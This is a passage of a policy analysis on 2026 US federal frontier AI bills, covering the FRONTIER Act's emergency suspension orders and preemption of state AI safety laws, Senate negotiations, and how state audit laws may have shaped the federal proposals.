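The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. This power would put the bill at level 6.

### What states could still do

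The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the three state frontier AI laws as examples of what the act aims to preempt. A state might argue that its existing law imposes no "new" obligation. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such requirements, which supports the sponsors' reading that the act covers existing laws.

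Laws that specifically protect minors would survive. If Utah had passed HB 286, its child-protection plan would probably remain in force while its safety framework requirement would not. The federal bar would also cover the Massachusetts Senate's independent risk evaluations.

The bill does not list whistleblower protection or release limits among the areas where states may not legislate, so it would block most of levels 2 to 5 without expressly blocking level 6. For example, California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI might fall outside the ban, although a court could still find that it conflicted with the federal system of emergency orders.

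States could also lose their powers before the federal replacements were working. Section 9, which limits the states, has no delayed start date, but the federal government would still have to write rules and license verifiers. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable license was issued to hire a verifier.

Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The sponsors also removed the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, so the preemption would cover a narrower subject but last until Congress changed it.

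LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23, with no further action by September.

### The Senate talks

The Senate proposal would give the government more power over releases than the House bill, whose emergency power requires an imminent risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. As Reuters describes it, their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let officials block releases of certain models they judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court.

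*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. As of September 14, the negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Without a text, it is impossible to tell how much of the state laws the bill would override or whether it borrows their wording.

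Congress has not enacted either the House or the Senate proposal.

### Do strong state laws raise the price of a federal deal?

Some evidence suggests that state laws have led supporters of preemption to offer more in return for it. In 2025 Obernolte and Cruz both backed the moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A year later, Obernolte was sponsoring legislation on outside audits and Cruz was negotiating a duty to prevent catastrophes. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI treats Obernolte's support for real duties on developers as a compromise in return for preemption.

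But other things changed besides state laws. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium had shown that preemption alone could not pass. Republicans would have needed Democratic support even without state frontier laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Concern about the models themselves also grew during 2026. The emergency orders and release limits are especially hard to attribute to state laws, because no state has a law with such provisions in force for frontier models.

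The yearly compliance audit is better evidence that states raised the standard a federal bill had to meet. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, after California and New York had dropped theirs, and the FRONTIER Act included one later that month. The Illinois law showed that the requirement could win votes from both parties, and it gave the state's representatives in Congress a reason to oppose a weaker federal law. The federal bill's drafters were already planning outside verification before Illinois' governor signed, so the state probably influenced the form of the audit more than the decision to require outside review.

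The opposite concern is that states are writing the text Congress will use to limit them. According to Trahan's summaries, the FRONTIER Act draws on three state laws and preempts laws of that kind. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the aim as a uniform standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI hoped for a similar result when it urged states to pass matching laws.

Congress can limit state laws without borrowing their text, as the 2025 moratorium showed. But the more closely state laws match, the easier a federal limit is to defend, because a sponsor can say that one federal law would adopt the states' rules nationwide. That argument is particularly useful to Democrats such as Trahan, whose supporters might never accept a bill that simply erased state protections.

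Both readings can be true, because state laws can give Congress a starting text and also lead their defenders to demand more before giving them up. So far, the federal proposals have gone beyond the text that states share, which is better evidence for the first reading than for a simple freeze at California's level.

The federal proposals could leave some companies with weaker duties than a state would impose. A developer earning $1 billion a year would face the risk evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's bill but would be too small for those in the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would have let Massachusetts impose its own rules again after three years, while under the FRONTIER Act the state would have to wait for Congress or the courts to act.

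The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will expire. The Massachusetts negotiators' deadline is two days later.
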